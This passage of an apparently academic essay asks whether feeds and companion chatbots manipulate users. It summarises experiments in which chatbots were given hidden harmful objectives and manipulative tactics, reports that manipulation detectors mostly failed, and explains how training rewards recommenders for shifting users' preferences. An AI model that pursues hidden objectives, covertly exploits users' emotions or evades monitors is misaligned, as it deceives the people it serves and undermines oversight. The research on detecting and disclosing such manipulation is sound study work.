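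This suggests that manipulation depends on whether the influencer hides her intention. Radim Bělohrad and Gregory Whitfield have defended accounts of this kind. The nurse doesn't hide her intention, even if her actions go unnoticed. The relative who sighs about how few years she has left may be open about her sadness but hide that she is sighing to get a visit. An account like this can therefore treat many guilt trips as manipulation, even though the target can see and hear everything the influencer does. It also explains why the alcohol lobby's warnings would be worse than the health ministry's, since only the intention differs.

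However, it does not cover Noggle's teenager who nags his mother for a phone, since his intention is obvious. His nagging is more than annoying, because it wears his mother down until she acts against her own judgement. Mike poses the same problem. If pressure of this kind is manipulation, manipulators need not hide anything, and hiddenness is at most a feature of manipulation that works by trickery.

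Klenk replaces hiddenness with carelessness. In his account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows her any reasons she has to do so. This covers Mike, who would have used guilt whether or not Janice learned anything about New York from it. The account is so broad that parents who distract a toddler count as manipulators. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

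The dispute matters less for Alice than for Janice, because neither system puts much pressure on Alice. If someone manipulates her, it is probably through something she doesn't know.

### What Alice cannot see

An influencer can hide at least five things: that it is influencing someone, who or what is behind the influence, what the influence is for, how it works, and which data about the person it uses. Sharely and the chatbot differ on all five.

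Alice is less likely to notice that something is influencing her on Sharely than in the chat. She may know vaguely that software ranks the posts, but a photo of her friends at a club looks like news about her friends. In the chat, the suggestion to go to a concert is openly a suggestion. The influence is less obvious in the question about her lonely evenings, which looks like sympathy rather than the first step towards a sale.

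The chat is more misleading than the feed about who is behind the influence. On Sharely, Alice sees her friends' names on the photos and an advertiser's name on the advertisement. Only the software that arranged them is hidden. The companion's name and personality hide a developer, an operator and a ticket seller, though Alice does at least know that she is talking to a machine. A feed can also carry generated content whose source is completely hidden. In a much-criticised experiment on Reddit, AI-written comments came from accounts that other users took for people.

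The largest difference is in how well users understand the system's aim. Nearly everyone knows that advertisements exist to sell things and that social networks try to keep people scrolling, so Alice's assumptions about Sharely are roughly right, even if she has never heard of Telos. But she probably assumes that a companion that asks about her evenings and then proposes a concert does so for her sake. Selling tickets for a commission is a hidden objective, meaning an aim that a system pursues in an interaction without telling the user. By the standard that Susser and colleagues applied to the cigarette warnings, it is hidden in a way that Sharely's pursuit of clicks is not.

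How the influence works is harder to see in the feed than in the chatbot conversation. Alice couldn't detect it from any single post, because the effect comes from the order of many posts and from the absence of others, such as a friend's picture of a quiet night in. She would have to compare her feed with one she never saw. A friend who read the transcript of her conversation with the chatbot might notice that the loneliness came up just before the tickets, but the transcript wouldn't show why training made that kind of response more likely.

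Alice also knows less about the data Sharely uses than about the data the chatbot uses. She never decided to tell Sharely how long she looked at each photo, whereas she told the chatbot about her evenings herself, and some chatbots let users read and delete the notes they save. But she doesn't know that what she tells the chatbot helps to sell tickets.

On balance, Sharely hides more about whether, how and with what data it influences her, while the chatbot hides more about who is behind the influence and why. One sentence disclosing the commission would remove much of the concealment in the chat. A sentence that did the same for a feed would be harder to write, since even the feed's engineers may not know which pattern produced a particular order of posts.

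### Experiments with hidden objectives

Experiments can test whether concealment makes influence more effective. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six conditions, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden objective and suggested manipulative tactics for pursuing it. The objective was harmful in two of these conditions, such as steering people towards high-risk investments, and beneficial in the other two. In the remaining two conditions, the chatbot had no hidden objective. Within each pair of conditions, the chatbot received a profile of the participant in one but not the other.

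Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. A harmful objective roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure ignores direction and includes participants whose chatbot had no hidden objective.

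Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could predict how far people's beliefs moved, and almost none could. The size of the change had almost no relation to whether a tool found manipulative tactics in the conversation, and only a weak relation to a general rating of persuasiveness. A transcript may therefore help Alice's friend less than one would hope.

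The experiment shows that a chatbot with a hidden objective can move people towards that objective. It does not show that the effect depended on hiding the objective, because it had no condition in which the chatbot pursued the same objective openly.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. The study randomly assigned 488 people to talk to a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, either in an ordinary chat window (250 people) or in one with a set of disclosures called DISARM (238 people). The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had the same instructions in both groups. Before each reply, it chose at most one manipulative tactic and one hidden incentive. Participants sent between seven and ten messages.

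The disclosures began after the chatbot's third reply, when participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and that named the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, replies that used a tactic carried a small tag reading "emotional", "cognitive" or "social". Participants who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might be working on them, and the incentive it might serve. A summary gave the number of tactics used so far and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

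Participants moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's objective in the ordinary chat and 3.30 points, or 78% less, with the disclosures. The difference, adjusted for topic, was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Participants who saw the disclosures also had less faith in the chatbot's good intentions, rating them 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 in the other group.

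The size of the shift should not be taken as typical. Smith and colleagues used the eight statements that had produced the largest changes in the earlier experiment, and participants chose among topics on which their initial belief and confidence were low. Low ratings tend to rise somewhat when measured again, regardless of what happens in between. This affects both groups equally, so the 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable than the percentage.

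Participants were randomly assigned to see the disclosures or not, so the disclosures almost certainly caused the difference. Much of the chatbot's influence evidently depended on participants not having the disclosed information or not thinking about it. This is good evidence that concealment can help a manipulative chatbot succeed.

The study is weaker evidence about the effect of concealing the objective alone. Participants learned the chatbot's objective, but they also read that it could be manipulative, saw its tactics explained, and received a description of better behaviour. Any of these might have put them on their guard, and Smith and colleagues say they cannot attribute the effect to any one component. Some participants may also have reported smaller changes because they did not want to admit that a chatbot they had been warned about had changed their minds.

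The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. If the warnings led people to push back, they may have both understood the manipulation better and received less of it afterwards. Isolating the effect of a hidden objective would require a group that reads a neutral statement of the chatbot's objective, without the word "manipulative" or any commentary. Giving the warnings to people talking to an honest chatbot would also help measure how much of the effect is general distrust.

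Awareness did not make most participants critical of the chatbot. About 40% of the messages in the disclosure group showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People mostly argued with its claims or asked it for something more specific.

The disclosures also relied on information that nobody outside a laboratory would have. DISARM read the chatbot's own plan, including the tactic it had chosen. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. An independent warning system for Alice's companion would have the same difficulty, although the companion's operator could already disclose the commission.

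### Writing assistants and warnings

Writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence may influence a writer's views, even though the writer sees every suggestion and can reject it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view, as did their answers in a survey afterwards.

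*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) followed this up with two experiments and 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Similar arguments presented as ordinary text had a smaller effect, so participants were probably not just responding to new information. Warning them about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift.

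The participants missed a pattern across many suggestions, each harmless on its own. This resembles the concealment on Sharely, although a language model generated all the text. How hidden an influence is therefore depends on the product's design as well as on whether the product selects content or writes it.

These warnings may have failed, despite the DISARM result, because they were more general. A statement that an assistant may be biased leaves the user to work out which suggestions to distrust, while DISARM pointed to particular phrases and explained their purpose. The difference in tasks may also matter, since people may hold a view more firmly once they have put it in their own words. No published experiment appears to have compared the two kinds of warning in the same product, so this explanation remains a guess.

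### Advertising inside chatbot answers

The commission in Alice's case has close counterparts in research on advertising. In *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers. Their 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. They had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they found out about the advertisements, many called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

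In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared a chatbot with a conventional search page. Just over 2,000 participants chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. About 22% chose a sponsored book when the search page displayed these books prominently. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, about 61% chose one, and most of them did not notice that it was promoting anything. Adding the label "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect.

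This comparison is unusually close to the one between Alice's feed and her companion, since one system arranged the options and the other talked about them. It suggests that talking about the options influenced people's choices more than arranging them did. But a search page hasn't learned a user's habits over years, as a feed can, and people lose nothing if they choose a free book they don't like.

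Companies have so far been more cautious than these experiments. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that advertisements would have a label, appear separately below the answer, and not influence it. Users can dismiss an advertisement or ask why they are seeing it. Social networks label paid posts in a similar way. If the company does as it says, users can tell that somebody paid, and the payment does not affect the advice.

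Alice's companion does neither. The recommendation is part of its conversation with her, so there is no separate box to label. Its operator could add a note to the message disclosing the commission, and some laws may require one. Going by the book experiment, such a note might make the recommendation more honest without making it much less effective.

### Could the influencer admit it?

According to a popular test, an influence is acceptable if it would still work after the influencer disclosed what he was doing. The test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to reveal every detail of every influence in advance. A canteen could put up a sign saying that it has placed the fruit at eye level so that people will eat more of it, and customers would probably still take the fruit. The nurse could describe everything she did during the operation, and the patient would thank her.

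The test works well for the chatbot's approach to Alice. Suppose the chatbot had written, "I asked about your lonely evenings because people often buy tickets after talking about them, and we earn a commission." She might still want to see the band, but the question would no longer sound like concern, and she would probably see the suggestion differently. The test correctly rules out this influence because it depends on a belief that Alice would give up if she knew the truth.

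Mike, however, passes the test, because he could tell Janice that he is trying to make her feel guilty so that she will stay at home, and she might still cancel. An armed robber passes even more easily, since his threat works best when the victim understands it. Defenders of the test can exclude coercion by limiting the test to hidden influence, but then they need another explanation of what is wrong with guilt trips. The test also fails some innocent people. Brandon invites Alice to a "quiet dinner" where thirty friends are waiting with a cake, and telling her about them would spoil the surprise.

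The experiments raise a more serious problem for the test. Sponsored recommendations kept most of their effect when labeled, and biased writing assistants kept theirs after a warning, so both pass if the test is read literally. More powerful influences are also more likely to keep working after disclosure, and therefore to pass. A company could even pass by writing a notice too dull for anyone to take in.

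The result of the test therefore depends largely on what the influencer has to disclose. A small label discloses that someone has paid, while DISARM also explained the aim and the technique, and most of the effect disappeared. The same influence could pass the test with the label and fail it with the explanation. Failing is a good reason to suspect that an influence depends on ignorance, but an influence may pass only because it is too strong for the disclosure to stop.

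## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Asking whether an influencer could admit what he is doing assumes that he is doing it on purpose. No employee of Telos decided to show Alice party photos before an advertisement, and nobody told the chatbot to bring up her loneliness before it mentioned a concert. If manipulation has to be intentional, there may be no manipulator in either case. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

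1. Manipulation requires certain intentions on the part of the manipulator.
2. Ranking models and language models have no intentions.
3. So ranking models and language models do not manipulate anyone.

Graff supports the first premise with a variation on the Sharely case. Alice has again been scrolling through her friends' photos and feels insecure about her evenings at home. This time she sees no advertisement, but Brandon happens to invite her to the concert, and she says yes. She may decide just as badly as before, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her. He didn't know her mood, so he could not have meant to use it.

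Some writers on chatbots also hold that manipulation requires intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) lists three components of manipulation: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and some way of denying it afterwards. The incentive can come from another person or system, but the intention has to be the manipulator's own.

The second premise is easy to accept for a ranking model, which scores posts and sorts them. It is less obvious for a language model, which can write out a plan. Even if both premises are true, they show only that the systems themselves do not manipulate. A company could still use a system to manipulate people, just as a fraudster can use a letter.

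### Manipulators who don't know what they are doing

Philosophers have doubted the first premise for reasons unrelated to machines. One is that the required intention could be any of several things. A manipulator might intend someone to buy a ticket, to buy it out of envy, or to fall short of their own standards in buying it. Marcia Baron requires only the first kind of intention. In her view, a manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, but he need not be aware of having this aim. A salesman who says whatever comes into his head until the customer signs would count as a manipulator, even if he hasn't thought about the customer's weaknesses.

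Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives when she thinks they pay her too little attention. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne suggests that people can even manipulate while consciously intending not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the examples of small children and people with certain personality disorders, whose behaviour is often called manipulative even where complicated intentions seem unlikely. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can still reply that Joan is not manipulative.

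These examples show at most that someone can manipulate without a conscious plan. Joan still has a mind, and her gifts are most naturally explained by a wish she doesn't acknowledge. A ranking model has no wishes. Recklessness is just as hard to attribute to it, because being reckless means taking a risk that one could have recognised and avoided. Baron's version fits Telos better than it fits the model, since the company wants clicks and lets software find ways of getting them.

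### Explaining the behaviour

A more radical answer is that manipulation does not require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) motivates this view with a hypothetical engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The horrified viewers, at least, seem to be victims of manipulation, although the engineer did not expect the algorithm to do this.

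If any influence that bypasses someone's reasoning counted as manipulation, however, manipulation would be everywhere. The same essay describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months since leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like this partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his reason but has not manipulated him.

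Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) argue in *Manipulative Machines* that an action or feature of X manipulates Y only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence Y, or others like Y, in that way. X can be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine. This condition separates the stranger's face from the algorithm. The face would look the same whatever effect it had on Daniel, whereas the algorithm shows the videos because they keep people watching.

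Biologists often explain a trait by its effects. Some orchids look like female insects, and males that try to mate with the flowers spread the pollen. The orchids don't intend this, but they look as they do because that appearance attracted insects in earlier generations. Training can similarly leave a system with a behaviour because of its effect on people.

The condition gives the right result for Brandon, who would have sent the same message if Alice had been in an excellent mood. Sharely, by contrast, put the party photos before the advertisement because this order had made people like Alice click. The condition is not meant to be sufficient for manipulation, since a bakery that leaves its window open because the smell attracts customers also meets it, and does no harm. The influence must also be objectionable, for example by bypassing someone's rational decision-making.

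The companion is harder to classify than the feed. It asked about Alice's evenings because similar responses scored well in training, and raters may have scored them highly just because they seemed kind. If so, the effect on ticket sales does not explain why the companion asked, just as Alice's mood does not explain Brandon's message. The companion satisfies the condition only if the raters were rewarding the same effect that later helped to sell the tickets, such as a feeling that the chatbot cares. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that was not needed for Sharely's model. It would not be needed here either if the operator also trained the chatbot on its sales.

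Graff thinks this approach moves in the right direction but is hard to use. Usually nobody can explain why a large neural network produced a particular output, and Telos should not escape criticism just because its model is hard to interpret. This is an objection to the condition as a practical test and does not show that the condition is false. It may be possible to apply the condition without explaining any single output. Engineers could retrain Sharely's model without rewarding clicks on advertisements. If party photos then stopped appearing before the advertisements, the clicks were part of the explanation. But only the company could run this test, so Graff's worry remains for everyone outside it.

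Pepp and colleagues tentatively recommend changing the concept of manipulation to better account for machines. Someone who prefers the old concept can therefore agree with them about how Sharely works and still apply the word "manipulation" only to people. Nyholm calls what technologies do "manipulation-like". The choice of term matters little if the influence is equally objectionable under either name.

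### Acting as if

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) also avoids the question of whether machines have minds, but it defines manipulation by the pattern of a system's behaviour instead of its origin. Under this definition, a system manipulates when it behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly.

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. It acts intentionally if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of the specific ways it is trying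 to change her. The definition leaves out harm, partly because people disagree about which changes are harmful.

The words "as if" cover systems that behave manipulatively without having an incentive. Suppose engineers set up a recommender with random settings and never train it. It receives no reward, so it has no incentives, but by chance it might covertly keep all sorts of users hooked. Carroll and colleagues count this as manipulation. They would even count a lookup table, a fixed list that pairs each situation with a response, if it had such effects on everyone in many different settings. They also recognise attempted manipulation, in which a system plans a covert influence that does not work on people. More often, "as if" is useful because outsiders rarely know exactly how a company trained its system and so cannot establish its incentives.

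Accepting this definition means judging systems by their behavior across many situations, regardless of their internal workings. One can accept it without believing that a system has a mind or deserves blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for building safe systems.

But they do need a way to decide which objectives count, because every behaviour fits some objective. Let x be anything that a system does, and define an objective f as follows:

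f(x) = 1, and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y

A system that pursued f would do exactly x. By this reasoning, even Brandon acts as if he had an incentive to influence Alice, since his objective could be to send her exactly this message at this moment.

As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest considering only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Get people to click on advertisements" is short and accounts for both the party photos in Alice's feed and very different posts in millions of others. "Invite Alice when she feels low" is also short, but it fits only one of Brandon's messages, because he writes to her in all her moods. For much the same reason, they think a lookup table would probably not be manipulative if it covertly influenced one person in one setting and otherwise acted at random. They don't say exactly how compact a description has to be, so some cases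 will be borderline.

The untrained recommender would not meet the condition Pepp and colleagues propose, because its effect on users doesn't explain why it behaves as it does. This seems the better result morally, since the influence is accidental, even if it keeps happening. The "as if" definition is more useful to a regulator who can observe a system's behaviour but not its history.

### Careless influence

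Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, which comes closer to the traditional idea that manipulators have a certain attitude. On this definition, manipulators are unconcerned with whether their influence reveals reasons, and this lack of concern is easier to find in a machine than an intention is.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator must also want something from the other person. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he argues that a machine's influence only has to be non-accidental instead, and that a technical function can make it so. One can say metaphorically that YouTube's recommender wants people to stay on the site, and support the metaphor by describing what the system optimises for. Klenk believes this allows a single account of influence by individuals, groups, recommenders and generative AI.

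Carelessness in this sense requires optimising for someone's response, so not every machine is careless, even though no machine cares about anything. Unlike Sharely's feed and the companion, an unranked feed does not optimise for any response from Alice. It orders posts with no regard for whether they give her reasons, but any effect on her mood is accidental.

Carelessness then depends on design and can vary in degree. A feed that also predicts whether users will call a post "worth your time" in a survey partly reflects their considered views. Training can make a chatbot less careless if raters reward accurate, well-argued answers. A chatbot that explains the success rates of two medical treatments may therefore do better by Klenk's standard than almost any feed. Alice's companion does badly in the conversation about the concert because, as far as we know from the story, neither its instructions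 nor its training required it to check whether its approach would help her judge the suggestion.

Klenk's account is broad when applied to machines, as it is when applied to parents with toddlers. A music app that picks the next song to keep someone listening reveals no reasons to her, and most people would not mind. If this counts as manipulation, showing that Sharely manipulates Alice does not by itself show that it wrongs her.

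Another of Klenk's proposals does not require a manipulator. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) separates manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour and defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. Since technology can enable injustice, Alice could be a victim of manipulation even if nothing had acted manipulatively towards her. This definition avoids the argument about intentions, but somebody would have to show that an injustice explains why she bought the tickets.

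### The company behind the system

People who complain that a feed manipulates them often mean that the company running it does. That could be true even if manipulation requires intentions and the feed has none, since the company is where intentions are most likely to exist. But Graff argues that they are surprisingly hard to find there too.

Graff first considers the intentions of the company as a whole. Most philosophers who believe in group intentions think that these belong to the group's members or reduce to the members' own intentions. One might instead attribute an intention to a company whenever doing so helps to explain its decisions and public statements. However, companies control their statements carefully, and what they reveal is often too general to show an intention to manipulate. Nys and Engelen, for example, find a manipulative intention in Google's advice to app developers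 that "to maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app". Graff replies that the advice mentions no particular kind of influence, and that a bakery that wanted to maximise its revenue could follow it too.

Attributing the intention to individual employees raises a different problem. A company can produce results that none of its staff could reasonably have foreseen, though the company as a whole could have. People cannot intend what they cannot foresee, so perhaps no engineer at Telos meant to exploit anyone's envy.

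This defence gets weaker with time. Suppose an analyst at Telos discovers and reports the pattern of party photos and advertisements, and the managers keep it because it makes money. They are now choosing to keep the pattern for its effect, even though they did not design it. Graff's argument is therefore strongest for influences that a company hasn't noticed, which is awkward because it gives companies a reason not to look for them.

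Negligence avoids much of this difficulty, because a person can be negligent about something she never foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that an algorithm might be called manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. Cardiff University's essay treats the algorithm as the manipulator but also says companies should take precautions before releasing it. A similar choice arises in law. In 2023 a Belgian man allegedly took his own life after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, and academics wrote in an open letter that a human in its place would have been guilty of incitement to suicide. Krook thinks proving criminal intent in an AI system may be impossible and suggests asking instead whether the system contributed to the harm.

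The companion's operator can less easily claim ignorance than Telos can. It wrote instructions that allow the chatbot to recommend events for a commission, and it knew that some users would be lonely. But the model may have been trained by a separate company, whose training gave the chatbot its sympathetic manner, while the operator added the commission. Each company can then argue that its contribution would have been fairly harmless without the other's.

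### Risks to autonomy

Graff prefers not to dispute the argument about intentions and to explain in another way why the influence is wrong. He leaves open whether to call it manipulation. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence that predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk is wrong if the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong.

Wrongful influence of this kind is a form of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever it intended. Exposing people to a risk can be enough to wrong them. Someone who exposes workers to asbestos wrongs them even if nobody can tell which of them will develop cancer, or whether the asbestos caused it. Likewise, one need not prove that the photos caused Alice to buy the tickets. Brandon is innocent on this view because he could not have known that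 his message carried such a risk.

The view depends on what autonomy is. For Graff, autonomy means being at least part author of one's own life, and he sets two conditions for it.

The first is that a person can, often enough, act for good reasons. Someone with toothache has a good reason to see a dentist who can relieve the pain. If he goes because of a subconscious impulse, he isn't acting for that reason. If the dentist bribed her way through dental school and can't help him, he is acting for a reason he wrongly thinks is good. Graff rejects the idea that a person is autonomous as long as her attitudes fit together, because oppression or manipulation could have produced all of them. He mentions the philosophical example of a wife who has learned to willingly put her husband's wishes before her own.

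The second condition is that a person's decisions fit her commitments and plans often enough. Alice could have equally good reasons to go dancing and to stay in and learn French. Once she has decided to learn French, that plan makes her evenings at home more important. One night out makes little difference, and she is free to change her mind. But if passing moods determine how she spends most of her evenings, that part of her life is no longer really of her own making.

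An influence can undermine either condition by weakening a person's abilities or by making them harder to use. For example, a feed might erode someone's ability to tell truth from falsehood, or it might present her with a falsehood that anyone would believe. It might damage the self-esteem she needs to pursue a project, or tempt her away from it at a weak moment. Such temptation best describes Alice's evening on Sharely. It also describes her evening with the companion, although Graff writes only about social media.

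Nys and Engelen object that views like this assume people would otherwise have decided autonomously, when ordinary surroundings distort their decisions all the time. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so social media only has to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. He thinks it may, because its algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life does not. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Graff says his examples are illustrations, not comprehensive evidence.

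The view also reopens the question of whose standards count. As Graff points out, Noggle could use the influencer's own standards in 1996 because he was judging the influencer's intentions. A view that doesn't rely on intentions needs another way to decide which of Alice's reasons are good. Graff's conditions are compatible with several theories of what makes a reason good, and these theories may disagree about whether loneliness was a good reason to buy the tickets. The conditions might also count posting a party photo as manipulation, since almost anyone who posts one can predict that it will make somebody envious. Graff can exclude this case by requiring a high probability of a substantial loss of autonomy, but he offers no precise threshold and doubts that one exists.

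Still, this answer is the least vulnerable to the original argument, because it requires no claim about a machine's inner life and places responsibility on people who could have acted on the risk.

### Can a chatbot have intentions when a feed cannot?

The arguments so far leave the second premise unchallenged. Graff declines to rely on algorithms having intentions because the idea is so controversial, but he is discussing ranking algorithms. A ranking formula doesn't represent what Alice feels or how a photo might change her feelings. A language model can take an aim stated in ordinary words and produce text about how to achieve it with a particular person. The chatbot in the DISARM experiment did roughly this when it chose a manipulative tactic and a hidden incentive before each reply.

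The case for calling this intent is stronger than it may sound. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition that co-author Henry Ashton based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could act otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The DISARM chatbot could have replied differently. It could tell from the next message whether a tactic was working, and its choice of tactic involved at least an implicit prediction. Whether it benefited is less clear, unless achieving an objective set by someone else counts as a benefit. A related test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The chatbot was at least set up to do this, because it had instructions to back off when participants resisted.

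One reason to doubt that the chatbot's plan showed an intention of its own is that Smith and colleagues supplied the objective and made it choose a tactic. Under other instructions, the same model might have protected participants from the influence it was exerting. People normally expect an intention to belong to whoever has it and to last for a while. A language model also learns from human writing, which is full of schemers, so it may reproduce the words of a scheme without having one, just as Shakespeare could write Iago's speeches without plotting against anyone. The written plan might not even produce the reply that follows it.

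An aim taken from someone else can still be a real one. A salesman also takes his aims from his employer and might argue the opposite case in another job, yet he intends to sell. The comparison with Shakespeare is also imperfect, since Othello is a character in the play and Alice is a real person who receives the speeches. But these replies show only that a chatbot with an objective works like something that has intentions. That is enough to predict that a chatbot instructed to sell tickets will look for an approach that suits the customer. It is probably not enough to blame the chatbot, though the people who wrote the instructions can be blamed.

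Intent probably does not separate Alice's two cases. Her companion had permission to suggest events, but it had no instruction to use her loneliness and did not need to write a plan. As far as anyone can tell, it raised the subject because training had made such questions likely, which is close to the reason Sharely showed her the photos. If the operator added a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to mention events when users feel low, the operator would have a specific manipulative intention, and the prompt would be proof of it. A manager at Telos could have the same intention and add a rule by hand that puts concert advertisements after party photos, but she would have to think of the pattern first, whereas the chatbot's operator could leave the details to the model.

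Feeds can have this advantage too. If a language model reorders a feed at the user's request, as Meta's researchers proposed, the platform could presumably add its own requests. Carroll and colleagues also note that a recommender optimising over many steps could plan to change a user gradually, if doing so increased its reward. The case for attributing something like intent to either kind of feed would be as good as it is for a chatbot with a sales target, and better than it is for a chatbot that merely has a sympathetic manner.

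## How training can reward influence nobody asked for

Sharely's ranking model and the companion influenced Alice in ways nobody had asked for, because similar outputs had scored well in training. This can happen whenever a system's outputs change the person whose reactions determine the score.

### When changing someone pays

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the system's decision, such as which posts to show, and another is its utility, the quantity that training maximises, such as clicks. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Such a chain means that the decision can change the variable, which in turn affects the utility.

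In their example, a feed's posts can change a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the feed can have a control incentive over her opinions. It cannot have one over the opinions she held before she opened the app, because no post can change those, even though they also affect her clicks.

The exact definition uses a thought experiment. Keep the posts that an optimal policy would show, but give the user the opinions she would have formed after seeing some other selection of posts, d. If U is the utility and O_d stands for those opinions, the feed has a control incentive over her opinions when, for every optimal policy,

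E[U with opinions O_d] ≠ E[U]

The posts are the same on both sides, so any difference in expected clicks comes from the change in her opinions.

A diagram shows whether such an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. Systems also don't always act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on characterising manipulation that too little data or training can prevent a system from doing so, and that a system with little power to change people has little to gain from trying. Whether acting on an incentive amounts to intent is a separate question.

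On Sharely, the party photos make Alice envious, and her envy leads her to click on the advertisement. Training rewards this influence only if it gives the photos credit for that later click. A model that scored each photo solely by whether she would like it might still make her envious, but it would gain nothing from her envy. In the chat, the question about her evenings makes her feel that somebody cares, and that feeling leads her to give a thumbs-up.

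### A feed that changes its user's taste

Let uₜ be a user's preferences at step t and xₜ the item she sees. Her reaction gives the feed a reward r(uₜ, xₜ), and the item may also change her preferences:

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, xₜ)

A short-sighted, or "myopic", feed picks whichever item has the highest reward now. A feed with a horizon of T steps picks the sequence with the highest total:

r(u₁, x₁) + r(u₂, x₂) + … + r(u_T, x_T)

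An item can therefore add to the reward in two ways, through the reaction it gets and through its effect on later reactions. Suppose calm posts always earn a reward of 5, while angry posts earn more each time because the user grows to like them.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Angry posts | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

A myopic feed compares an immediate reward of 5 for a calm post with 4 for an angry one, so it shows the calm post. A feed that plans three steps ahead compares a total reward of 15 for calm posts with 18 for angry ones, so it shows angry posts from the start, even though the first brings slightly less reward. Designers often reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. In this example, the planning feed still chooses angry posts if γ is above about 0.43.

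The myopic feed is not entirely safe, because a short horizon removes the reward for starting the change but not for exploiting it. If the feed once shows an angry post at random to gather data, the next angry post will earn 6, which is more than 5, so the feed will keep showing angry posts.

It is also unclear which of the user's tastes should count. Three angry posts are worth only 12 by the taste she started with, so by that standard the feed has served her badly. But they are worth 24 by the taste she has at the third step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem with a formal model in which a person's standards can change and the AI system can influence them. It compares eight natural definitions of what such a system should aim for. All of them may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

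### Simulated and deployed feeds

Simulations suggest that ranking systems can learn to increase long-term engagement by changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when their preferences lay in certain regions, so moving them there raised engagement. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users strongly towards one such region and scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one trained only for immediate engagement. But when the researchers judged the chosen items by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99.

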